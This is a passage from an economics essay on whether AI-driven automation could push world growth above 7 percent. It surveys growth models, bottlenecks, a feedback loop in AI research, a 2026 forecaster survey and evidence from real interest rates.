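All 13 economies began their fast growth well behind the richest countries. Six of them reached high incomes, and all six have since slowed. In Pritchett and Summers' data, Japan's growth per person fell from 9.0 percent a year in the 1960s to 3.4 percent after 1970, and averaged 0.6 percent from 1991 to 2011. South Korea's fell from 8.4 to 4.4 percent after 1991. We would expect this slowdown if fast growth came from copying richer countries and there was less and less left to copy, but we would also expect it from regression to the mean.

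No advanced economy has grown at 7 percent or more for long in peacetime. The commission goes further and says that advanced economies "cannot grow" that fast, because they have to invent what others can learn. But the record covers only the rates of invention achieved so far, so it does not show how fast an advanced economy would grow if invention became much faster.

The fast growers also provide evidence on whether an economy can absorb new technology at such a pace. China built the factories, power stations and housing for growth of nearly 10 percent a year and moved a large part of its workforce into new jobs. If frontier technology improved much faster than it does now, the need to build and retrain would probably not hold growth below 7 percent. But none of these economies came close to growing 30 percent a year for decades, and the American war economy reached only 18 percent for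 three years.

### A world growing at 7 percent

Catch-up growth could lift world growth to 7 percent only if nearly all poorer countries boomed at once. Rich countries have roughly one seventh of the world's people and 40 percent of its output at purchasing power parity. If their output grows by 2 percent a year, output in the rest of the world has to grow by about 10.3 percent a year at first for the world to reach 7 percent. Werker found only 33 countries that had sustained even 10 percent growth for eight years, and they did so at different times.

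Fast growth in the largest countries would not be enough to push world growth above seven percent. Pritchett and Summers calculated that if China and India kept growing as fast as they did from 2000 to 2010 and the rest of the world grew by 2 percent a year, the world economy would grow by 3.5 percent a year from 2013 to 2023 and by about 4.5 percent a year in the following decade.

The poorer countries would also need somewhere to sell their goods. South Korea and Taiwan could increase their exports enormously because they were small compared with the world market, but the world as a whole has no outside customers. The commission concluded that the market could absorb the exports of many developing countries at once, partly because growing countries also buy more. But it was considering the early stages of development, not a world in which most countries grow by 10 percent a year.

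Even a boom in every poor country would end fairly soon. In the example, people outside the rich countries start with a quarter of the rich countries' income per person. If world output grows by 7 percent a year and population shares stay the same, they catch up after about 22 years. Growth then falls back to 2 percent unless growth at the frontier speeds up.

For 7 percent growth to last, frontier output per person would have to grow by about 6 percent a year at current population growth, and by 7 percent once population levels off. If ideas get harder to find as quickly as Bloom and colleagues estimate, 6 percent technology growth would require research effort to grow by about 19 percent a year, doubling every four years. Research effort grew by a little over 4 percent a year in the twentieth century. The number of human researchers cannot keep doubling every four years, so either ideas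 would have to become much easier to find, or research would have to stop depending on the number of people who do it.

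## AI that replaces labour: the case for a jump and the bottlenecks

If machines could do research, one of the main obstacles to lasting growth of 7 percent would disappear. The broader economic case for an AI-driven jump is that growth would keep speeding up if machines could do all the work people now do. Many sceptical economists accept the mathematics but expect a few hard-to-automate tasks to hold back the rest of the economy for a long time.

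### From full automation to faster growth

The argument assumes that AI and robots can do every job, including research, more cheaply than people. Companies could then buy more AI and robot workers, as they now buy machines. These workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more of them. Growth accelerates if doubling everything that output can buy, including better technology, more than doubles output.

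The production function from the first section shows what changes. With a capital share of one third, output today is

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

If capital, K, grows eightfold while technology, A, and labour, L, stay the same, output only doubles, because the same people have to run eight times as many machines. Now replace the people with AI workers, R, which companies build:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × R^(2/3)

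With eight times as many machines and AI workers, output grows eightfold. The diminishing returns that slow growth in the Solow model are gone.

Full automation alone does not make growth explosive. In the earlier Solow example, capital is worth three years of output and grows by 3 percent a year. If full automation left those numbers unchanged, output could grow by 3 percent a year indefinitely without new technology or more people. For output to grow by 30 percent a year at the same investment rate, the capital stock, including the AI workers, would have to produce its own value in about eight months instead of three years. The size of the initial jump therefore depends on how much an AI worker costs compared with what it produces.

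Improvements in technology accelerate growth further. Before automation, a single improvement raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. After full automation, a single improvement makes capital grow faster from then on, because the same capital produces more and people can invest more. Ideas getting harder to find slows this acceleration but does not stop it, because research spending grows with output.

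*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, contains an early version of the argument. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, explain that growth in this model can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, but that bottlenecks may prevent it. Davidson argues that AI systems could restart the loop that falling fertility broke, by replacing the growing population that once turned more output into more ideas. Davidson also finds that many models designed to explain steady growth predict explosive growth once capital can substitute very well for labour.

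Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023 and asked how strong the returns would have to be. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a critical essay by Samuel Hammond, describes their result. Let a be the returns to the inputs that output can buy, so that 1 percent more of all of them raises output by a percent. From Bloom and colleagues' data, 1 percent more research eventually raises TFP by about 0.32 percent. Growth accelerates if

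a + 0.32 > 1

Today output can buy machines but not people, so a is about one third and the sum is 0.65. With full automation and no other scarce inputs, a is 1 and the sum is 1.32. Growth would still accelerate if a were 0.7, for example because land and other fixed resources accounted for 30 percent of production.

### Weak links

This condition assumes that inputs replace each other fairly easily. Jones and Tonetti assume instead that production needs many different tasks and that more of one is a poor substitute for another. The scarcest tasks, or weak links, therefore limit output, just as a car factory with unlimited engines is still limited by its supply of wheels.

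Jones and Tonetti measure how well tasks replace each other by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. With two equally important tasks and σ at 0.5, for example,

output = 1 / (1/x + 1/y)

Two units of each task give one unit of output. If AI raises x to infinity, output only doubles.

For the whole economy, suppose AI makes the output of some tasks unlimited, and those tasks account for a share s of GDP. If nothing else changes,

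new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5, making an input with a share s of GDP unlimited and free raises output by a factor of 1/(1−s). Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent. The table applies the formula to larger shares, counting work that people could do remotely on a computer as half of labour income, or a third of GDP, as Jones and Tonetti do.

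| Tasks with unlimited output | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2 percent of GDP | 0.9 percent | 2 percent | 6 percent |
| All cognitive labour, a third of GDP | 19 percent | 50 percent | 240 percent |
| Tasks worth 95 percent of GDP | 3.6-fold | 20-fold | 8,000-fold |

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, based mainly on a large literature on how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly finds elasticities below 1. A survey of those estimates suggests 0.3, while more recent papers find 0.4 to 0.7. These figures should be upper limits for σ, because they include cases in which firms respond by automating more tasks.

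The history of computers also suggests that computing is not a good substitute for other tasks. If it were, its share of income should have risen as it became cheaper. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent.

The formula probably understates the gain from automating cognitive work, because it treats the people who used to do that work as idle. If they all moved to the remaining jobs, doubling the labour there, the gain with σ at 0.3 would be about 48 percent instead of 19 percent. That would still be a one-time gain, and retraining everyone would take years.

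### What automation contributed in the past

Jones and Tonetti also use this framework to estimate how much past growth depended on automation. In their model, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker. Because the two cost the same at that point, the switch doesn't immediately raise productivity, but productivity grows afterwards as machines keep improving faster than people.

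To measure this gain, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks firms had automated at different dates, so they asked OpenAI's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one. By these estimates, the automated share for US private business rose from about 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. They combine the estimates with official data on output, capital and labour, and assume that firms usually automate the tasks with higher-than-average labour costs first.

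They find that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth between then and 2023. Better machines would have helped less and less, because the tasks that people still did would have limited output.

This supports the earlier suggestion that growth needs new technologies just to stay steady. But the estimate depends heavily on the AI tool's answers. If automation was actually half as fast as estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti call their draft preliminary and plan to repeat the measurement.

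### A slow explosion

For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. In this version, people spend a fixed share of output on research, and ideas get harder to find about as quickly as Bloom and colleagues estimated. New ideas improve machines much more than they improve people's work, so more tasks become worth automating, which raises output and pays for more research.

They simulate two versions. In one, machines keep improving at the average pace of US private business since 1950. In the other, all machines improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people did. The table gives results that Jones presented in May 2026.

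| | Machines improve as in the past | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per person in 2040, percent a year | 2.3 | 13.0 |
| Income per person in 2040, compared with the old trend | 4 percent higher | 3.2 times as high |
| Further ahead | 15 percent higher in 2060 | 23.5 times as high in 2050 |

Even the fast version stays well below Davidson's 30 percent threshold in 2040. It also assumes growth was above 4 percent at the start of the simulation, around 2020, but actual growth was lower. If all machines instead began in 2026 to improve as computers do, growth would reach 13 percent in about 2046 on the same path.

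The long-run outcome depends on whether firms can eventually automate the last few tasks. If they can, growth explodes in both versions, and in the March 2026 draft, income in the fast version becomes infinite around 2060. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the slow version, these two futures are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so we could not use growth data from the coming decades to determine which one to expect.

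### Is the assumed pace too slow?

The blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) accepts much of the model but expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The blogger thinks the elasticity stops mattering once people no longer do any of the essential tasks, so the forecast depends mainly on how soon that happens. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some jobs, such as rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten classroom, for at least several more decades. The blogger expects that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of those jobs are needed for growth.

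The pace makes an enormous difference. In Jones and Tonetti's data, firms automate about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. At that rate, it would take more than 170 years to reduce the share that people do from 19 percent to 1 percent. At 4 percent a year, roughly the rate in the computer industry, it would take about 75 years, and at 20 percent a year about 15. (In the simulations, the rate rises over time.)

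The blogger's main evidence is that AI has quickly matched or overtaken people on many cognitive tests and can complete increasingly long tasks. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they miss most of this progress. But the forecast also depends on robots doing general physical work by about 2030, and the evidence for that is weaker. The blogger cites two papers on robot dexterity and argues that the remaining problems are mostly ordinary hardware engineering. Even if that is right, companies would still have to build and install the robots.

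Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points to several things that the model leaves out:

- Companies have strong reasons to direct research at the tasks that hold them back, whereas new ideas in the model improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern.
- The model does not separate AI research from other research, so AI cannot speed up its own development in particular.
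- AI may make research itself easier, for example by helping scientists find and combine earlier work.
- Companies could invest in digital workers directly, which would ease the shortage of human labour.

All of these would speed up growth, but Coey does not estimate by how much and admits that suggesting such changes is far easier than modelling them.

### Epoch's model and its reassessment

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a model built by the research organisation Epoch AI, produces much faster growth. It combines a standard model of the economy with estimates of how investment in chips and algorithms leads to automation. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reassessed what Epoch had learned from GATE and were surprised by how little automation it took to produce very fast growth.

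| Share of tasks that AI can do | GWP growth in GATE, percent a year |
|---|---|
| 30 percent | Can exceed 20 |
| 50 to 70 percent | About 30 |
| 40 percent, with three added obstacles | 12 |

Growth becomes explosive around the point of full automation even with three added obstacles: AI companies capture only part of the value they create, investors don't know how much AI will be able to automate, and workers cannot move to other tasks.

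GATE's results differ from Jones and Tonetti's partly because its default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6, twice their value. But Potlogea and Ho report that even much stricter bottlenecks usually fail to prevent a large acceleration. With σ at 0.6, unlimited output of tasks worth 30 percent of GDP raises total output by about 73 percent in the static formula above. If AI delivered that gain over three years, growth would average 20 percent a year and then fall back. Growth of 20 percent is therefore possible with 30 percent of tasks automated, despite weak links, but it would last only if automation kept spreading.

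GATE's default forecasts are hard to believe, as Potlogea and Ho acknowledge. The model predicted growth of 23 percent in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. It also implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of GWP, when the largest announced project was worth $500 billion. With the first two obstacles included, the implied investment is still about 15 percent of GWP.

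Potlogea and Ho treat the gap as some evidence that companies invest too little. It could equally mean that GATE overestimates the returns to AI, and they accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. GATE omits robotics, the time that businesses need to adopt new technology, and market power, but it also omits improvements in TFP, which would raise growth. Potlogea and Ho conclude that the evidence does not justify near-certainty either way, such as giving growth above 30 percent this century a chance of less than 1 percent or more than 99 percent.

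### How fragile is the explosive result?

Hammond argues that the explosive forecasts are very sensitive to the value of a. In the simplest model with full automation and fixed technology, the growth rate is constant if a is exactly 1. If a is slightly lower, growth eventually fades, and if it is slightly higher, output reaches infinity. Hammond thinks that Davidson, and Erdil and Besiroglu, almost assume their result.

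Including research weakens the objection, because growth then accelerates for any a above 0.68 rather than only at one exact value. Roodman points out that steady growth also needs an exact value. But a small change in a greatly changes how fast growth accelerates. The table shows how long growth would take to rise from 3 to 30 percent a year under the simple condition above, if it followed a smooth accelerating path and λ were 1.

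| Returns to inputs that output can buy (a) | a + 0.32 | Years from 3 to 30 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.65 | Never |
| 0.70 | 1.02 | About 1,500 |
| 0.80 | 1.12 | About 280 |
| 1.00 | 1.32 | About 120 |

Even with full automation, the feedback from increasing returns would take more than a century to raise growth from 3 percent to 30 percent. If cheap AI workers first raised growth to 10 percent, it would reach 30 percent after about 28 more years. A forecast of explosive growth soon after automation therefore depends mostly on the initial jump, because increasing returns imply that growth would accelerate but not that it would do so within decades.

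Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation is also close to an edge. They summarize the strength of the feedback in a single number, Φ. In the version where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Otherwise, long-run growth per person is

Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

Their estimate of Φ for private business is 0.95, which implies long-run growth of 19 percent a year if the population grows by 1 percent a year. If Φ were 0.90, long-run growth would be 9 percent, and at 0.80 it would be 4 percent. If the population stopped growing, as the UN expects to happen worldwide in the 2080s, long-run growth would be zero for any Φ below 1. These long-run figures are not very informative, but they hardly affect growth over the next few decades because the economy approaches them so slowly.

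Hammond also doubts that the 0.32 would stay constant. Each additional AI researcher might add less than the last, and he expects the return to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough. Bloom and colleagues' estimate already allows for ideas getting harder to find, but only at the rate they observed with human researchers. Nobody knows whether that rate would hold if research effort grew a thousandfold in a few years. Hammond expects AI to work like the general-purpose technologies in Philippon's additive model, raising growth temporarily, though possibly dramatically.

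### Energy, experiments, regulation and demand

Even if machines did all the work, other bottlenecks could remain. Bayesian Investor expects the main limits after 2030 to involve energy rather than labour. At 30 percent growth, the economy would be almost 14 times as large after ten years, so the world would need to build power stations extraordinarily fast or use far less energy per unit of output. Hammond quotes the historian Ian Morris, who says there aren't enough resources of the kinds we now use to produce 30 times today's GDP. The economy would reach that level in about a century at the 3.5 percent growth Morris was discussing, but in 13 years at 30 percent.

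A scarce input can matter even if it is a small part of the economy today, because it becomes more valuable and its share of GDP rises as other things become abundant. By the formula for weak links, an input that now accounts for 5 percent of GDP and cannot grow at all would limit output to 20 times its present level if σ is 0.5, or 3.6 times if σ is 0.3. If output grew 30 percent a year, it would reach those limits in about 11 and 5 years, respectively. Energy supply can grow, so it would limit output less tightly, but the example shows how explosive growth could begin and end within a decade.

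Physical experiments could limit research in the same way. A clinical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years no matter how many AI scientists design it. If experiments account for half of research costs and their number stays fixed, unlimited thinking would double research output with σ at 0.5 and raise it by about 35 percent with σ at 0.3. AI scientists might choose better experiments or replace some with simulations, and robots could run more of them at once, but some slow steps would probably remain in fields such as medicine.

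Governments and local communities can also slow AI development and deployment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. It argues that even minor obstacles to deploying AI would reduce the revenue that pays for more computing power. Such obstacles are more likely to delay a jump than to prevent it, unless most countries with advanced AI adopt similar restrictions.

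Hammond's last objection is that demand is limited. People have only 24 hours a day to consume things, and a pizzeria that keeps getting more productive eventually runs out of people who want more pizza. He argues that if owners spent all their income on building more machines, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse.

The pizza example is not convincing for the whole economy, because people can switch to other products. In Horii's model, this switching keeps GDP growing even though the output of each product levels off. Investment also counts towards GDP, so output could grow very fast for years while companies built power stations, factories and robots, as long as investors expected to profit later.

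A stronger version of the demand argument is that customers may want a person to do some jobs. Hammond points out that machines can already pour coffee, yet people still pay baristas. If customers insist on human carers, teachers or performers, even the most capable machines cannot replace them. As other goods became almost free, such services would make up most of spending, and GDP growth could slow to the rate at which those services improve. Jones and Tonetti's case in which some tasks always need people would then apply even if AI were capable of every task.

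### Does AI research already speed itself up?

The feedback may appear first in AI research, since better AI can help build still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues examine when this would become self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would speed up even if human labour and training compute stayed the same. Their loop has three links: more research improves algorithms, better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Progress accelerates if the product of the three links' strengths is above 1.

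They estimate the first link from recent growth. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, so developers need a third as much computing power each year to train a model of the same ability. Research inputs, mainly staff and computing power for experiments, have also tripled each year. A given percentage increase in research inputs therefore produces about the same percentage increase in efficiency, which makes the first link about 1.

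For the second link, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 points. To keep the process going without more people or chips, those 7 points would have to roughly triple research effort, or raise it by about 15 percent per point.

Nobody has measured the third link well. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly from a survey in which staff at the AI company Anthropic said its Claude models made them about four times as productive. Over roughly the same period, from February 2025, Claude models gained 16 points on the index. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, below the 15 percent threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

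The true figure is probably lower than 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and labour is only one input to AI research. But they also believe the effect per point is growing, so an average since early 2025 may understate the latest value.

The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have improved. The table shows what the threshold would be under other published estimates of that rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, with their other numbers unchanged.

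| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per index point, percent |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18 |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 15 |
| 3.5-fold | 13 |
| 10-fold | 7 |

With the highest estimate, 9 percent would already be enough. But research inputs may have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation therefore suggests, but can't establish, that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining.

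Direct evidence on the third link is still missing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that current evaluations measure parts of the loop, but not how better AI research ability affects the productivity of later AI development. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI use, and could run randomized trials of how more capable models affect research.

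Even if the loop became self-sustaining, it might not last. AI could first improve the parts of model training that are easy to check, then reach parts it can't improve. If software already uses half of a chip's capacity, a better version can only double its speed. Computing power could also limit progress, because adding more AI researchers may achieve little if they have to wait for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of the research computing power OpenAI used in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

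Faster AI progress also need not mean faster economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate in the near term on abilities that are easy to test, such as coding and mathematics, than on those needed across the wider economy. They also cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which about nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

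## What economists and other forecasters expect

Since the models of an AI-driven jump give such different results, we can also look at what informed people expect after weighing the arguments, and at what investors seem to expect.

### A survey of economists and AI experts

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public how AI will affect the US economy. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies and the rest at think tanks and similar organisations. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete.

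To separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about its economic effects, Karger and colleagues described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030, and asked how likely each was and how fast the economy would grow in each case.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person one day; unloading dishwashers in some homes | 38.6 percent |
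| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days; driving taxis anywhere a person can | 47.4 percent |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks, better than people; years of research in months or days; robots that can help in any home or factory | 14.0 percent |

An ability counted only if AI could perform it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios described what AI could do but not how widely businesses used it, so respondents had to judge how quickly adoption would follow. The other groups gave the rapid scenario similar chances, with superforecasters at 12.6 percent, AI experts at 16.1 percent and the public at 18.1 percent.

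The next table gives each group's median forecast for the growth of total US output. The figures for 2030 and 2050 are yearly averages for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. "Unconditional" forecasts take all three scenarios into account. The last column gives the range from the median 10th-percentile forecast to the median 90th-percentile forecast.

| Group | Unconditional, 2030 | Unconditional, 2050 | Rapid AI, 2030 | Rapid AI, 2050 | Range for rapid AI, 2050 |
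|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 1.0–7.0 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.3–9.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 1.0–7.0 |
| General public | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.5–7.1 |

The unconditional forecasts are close to the US growth rate of the last decade, though most official and private projections are lower. These forecasts are consistent with respondents expecting AI to have an effect. Economists expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 58.3 percent in 2050, so output can keep growing at the same rate only if productivity grows faster. They forecast growth in output per hour will rise from 1.9 to 2.5 percent a year. In the slow scenario, their median forecast for total growth is only 2.0 percent at both dates.

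Even with rapid AI progress, the median economist expects growth of only 3.5 percent in 2050, far below the faster of Jones and Tonetti's simulations. The US economy would then be about 25 percent larger in 2050 than in the unconditional forecast. Economists most often explained their low forecasts by pointing to slow and uneven adoption, as with electricity and personal computers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own survey, also lists ageing, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Several economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts more often expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs.

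### The chance of growth above seven percent

The upper end of the forecasts matters more than the median for judging how likely a jump in growth is. In the rapid scenario, the median economist gives about a 10 percent chance to growth of 7 percent or more in 2050. Economists give that scenario a 14 percent chance, so it adds about 1.4 percentage points to the overall probability of such growth. The other scenarios add little. Without assuming any scenario, the median economist forecasts 2.5 percent growth in 2050, with a 90th percentile of 5 percent. A bell curve fitted to those two figures gives about a 1 percent chance of growth above 7 percent. Together, these answers seem to support an overall probability of 1 to 3 percent.

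Karger and colleagues also combined the individual forecasts into one distribution for each group, which preserves the views of people far from the median. The chances of growth above 10 percent in 2050 are small but not negligible:

| Group | Unconditional chance of growth above 10 percent | Chance with rapid AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.9 percent | 5.0 percent |
| AI experts | 1.4 percent | 10.4 percent |
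| Superforecasters | 0.4 percent | 5.6 percent |
| General public | 0.8 percent | 7.4 percent |

These figures depend on the bell curves that Karger and colleagues fitted to each person's answers. A bell curve gives very little weight to extreme outcomes, and it poorly represents someone who expects either ordinary growth or an explosion, with little in between. The AI experts disagree with each other much more than the economists do. In the rapid scenario, a quarter of the AI experts gave a central forecast of at least 10 percent for 2050, whereas three quarters of the economists gave 4.5 percent or less. But no group's median comes near Davidson's threshold of 30 percent.

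### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

Karger and colleagues divided the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts. About 79 percent comes from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario, and another 5 percent from their uncertainty about which scenario will occur. Disagreement between economists about growth in the same scenario accounts for 16 percent, and disagreement about how likely the scenarios are accounts for only 0.3 percent. For 2050, the two shares due to disagreement are 19 and 0.3 percent. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy.

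Cunningham (2025) had concluded the reverse in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, which collects 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. In a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, he writes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." The estimates range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Twelve are below 3 points, and the other two are 18 and 30.

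The lowest estimate, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, shows how much forecasts depend on assumptions about what AI can do and how widely firms adopt it. Acemoglu starts from a finding that AI could affect 20 percent of tasks in the US economy, and assumes that firms can profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. If AI cuts labour costs on these tasks by 27 percent, and labour accounts for somewhat more than half of total costs, productivity rises by about 0.7 percent over the decade, or 0.07 percent a year. If AI instead delivered the same savings on every task, the same calculation would give about 15 percent over the decade, or 1.4 percent a year, roughly twenty times as much.

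Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's estimate of 18 percent assumes that AI can do all work within 20 years. The estimate of 30 percent comes from Epoch's GATE model. Both are total growth rates rather than additions to growth, and both are scenarios rather than forecasts. Ege Erdil, the lead author of the GATE paper, does not expect 30 percent growth in the US over the next ten years. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, extends such estimates to 2035 and finds a gap of nearly a quadrillion dollars, but part of that gap comes from comparing forecasts with scenarios that their own authors don't expect so soon.

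Both findings can be correct because they describe different groups of people. Among the surveyed economists, views about AI hardly affect growth forecasts, because they expect similar growth across the AI scenarios. Their median forecast for 2030 is 2.6 percent in the moderate scenario and 3.3 percent in the rapid one. An economist who moves 20 percentage points of probability from the moderate to the rapid scenario raises expected growth by only 0.14 points. If that economist thought rapid AI would bring 30 percent growth, the same change would raise expected growth by about 5.5 points. Disagreement about AI therefore affects growth forecasts much more among people who think AI could transform growth than among those who don't.

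Karger and colleagues' method may also understate how much of the disagreement comes from different views of AI. Two economists can imagine different AI capabilities when they read the same scenario, and the calculation then counts this difference as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because the written explanations suggest that respondents understood the scenarios in much the same way. Those who departed from the descriptions usually imagined faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics, which could still matter if physical tasks are the weak links. The rapid scenario also covers "most" tasks, whereas Korinek and Suh assume all of them, and Jones and Tonetti's model shows how much the last few tasks can matter.

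### Forecasts for the world economy

These US forecasts do not apply directly to the world economy, where population growth and catch-up growth contribute more. Cunningham also collected some estimates for other countries, which suggest that AI will at first help rich countries most. IMF researchers expect AI to raise productivity in Europe by about 1 percent in total over five years. In their preferred scenario, the gain is more than four times as large in Luxembourg as in Romania, because richer countries have more of the office work that AI can do. In 2023, Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise world GDP by 7 percent over ten years, or about 0.7 percentage points a year.

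The median economist expects that rapid AI progress would add one percentage point to US growth in 2050. If it added as much in every rich country and nothing elsewhere, world growth would rise by about 0.4 points, because rich countries produce about 40 percent of world output. If poorer countries adopted AI just as quickly, world growth would rise by one point, from about 3 to 4 percent, which is still well short of 7 percent.

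Forecasts of explosive world growth are usually conditional. Karger and colleagues cite Erdil and Besiroglu, who give it about a 50 percent chance by 2100 if people develop AI that can broadly replace human labour. Someone who thought there was a 60 percent chance of such AI in time would put the chance of explosive growth at 30 percent, plus the chance that it happens without such AI. Christensen and colleagues asked experts about world growth directly and unconditionally, but they did so before the current boom in AI, so their survey is weak evidence of how experts now see the chance of a jump.

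### What interest rates imply

Financial markets offer a different kind of forecast, because investors lose money when they are wrong. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2024) that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise if people expect AI to transform the economy.

People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Lenders must then offer savers a higher rate. In a standard model,

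real interest rate = impatience + θ × growth of consumption per person

Impatience is how much less people value consumption a year from now than consumption today, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If impatience is 1 percent a year and θ is 1, steady growth of 2 percent implies a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies a rate of 31 percent.

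Interest rates should also rise if people expect AI to kill everyone, since savings would then be worthless. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses the same reasoning to argue that investors consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do essentially any task a person can, unlikely by 2043. It adds that if investors expected AGI, companies it could replace should lose value and companies that supply it should gain.

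In 2025, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 2.5 percent, up from slightly below zero at the end of 2021. The 2025 yield is far below what the model implies if investors are confident that growth will jump, but a modest chance of a jump would barely raise the yield. The table gives the yield on a 30-year bond if growth is 2 percent for ten years and may then jump for the remaining twenty, with impatience at 1 percent and θ at 1.

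| Chance of a jump after ten years | Bond yield if growth jumps to 10 percent | Bond yield if growth jumps to 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 percent | 3.0 percent |
| 10 percent | 3.3 percent | 3.4 percent |
| 25 percent | 3.7 percent | 4.0 percent |
| 50 percent | 4.7 percent | 5.4 percent |
| Certain | 8.3 percent | 20.9 percent |

The yield rises so little at first because the bond keeps its full value to savers if no jump occurs. A 10 percent chance of a jump can lower the bond's price by at most 10 percent, which adds less than 0.4 points to the yield when spread over 30 years. The observed yield of 2.5 percent is below the first row, but that row depends on a guess about impatience. If impatience is zero, steady growth implies a yield of 2 percent, and the remaining half point would imply a 14 to 18 percent chance of a jump. Interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors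 do not consider a jump nearly certain, but they only weakly indicate whether investors put the chance at 1 percent or 15 percent.

Real interest rates also change for reasons unrelated to AI, such as central bank policy, government borrowing and ageing populations. The rise since 2021 came while central banks were fighting inflation, so it does not show that investors have started to expect a jump in growth.

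Investors who do expect one may also have little reason to bet on it. They might have to wait many years for bond prices to fall, and they would collect their winnings when everyone is much richer, or not at all if the outcome is extinction. Bonds could therefore stay mispriced for a long time.

Some people may not expect to become richer. In Korinek and Suh's scenario of full automation, wages fall by about 85 percent even as output grows rapidly. Workers who feared this would save more, which would push interest rates down. The argument works best if the people who hold most of the wealth expect to share in the growth.

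### How much the survey can support a baseline

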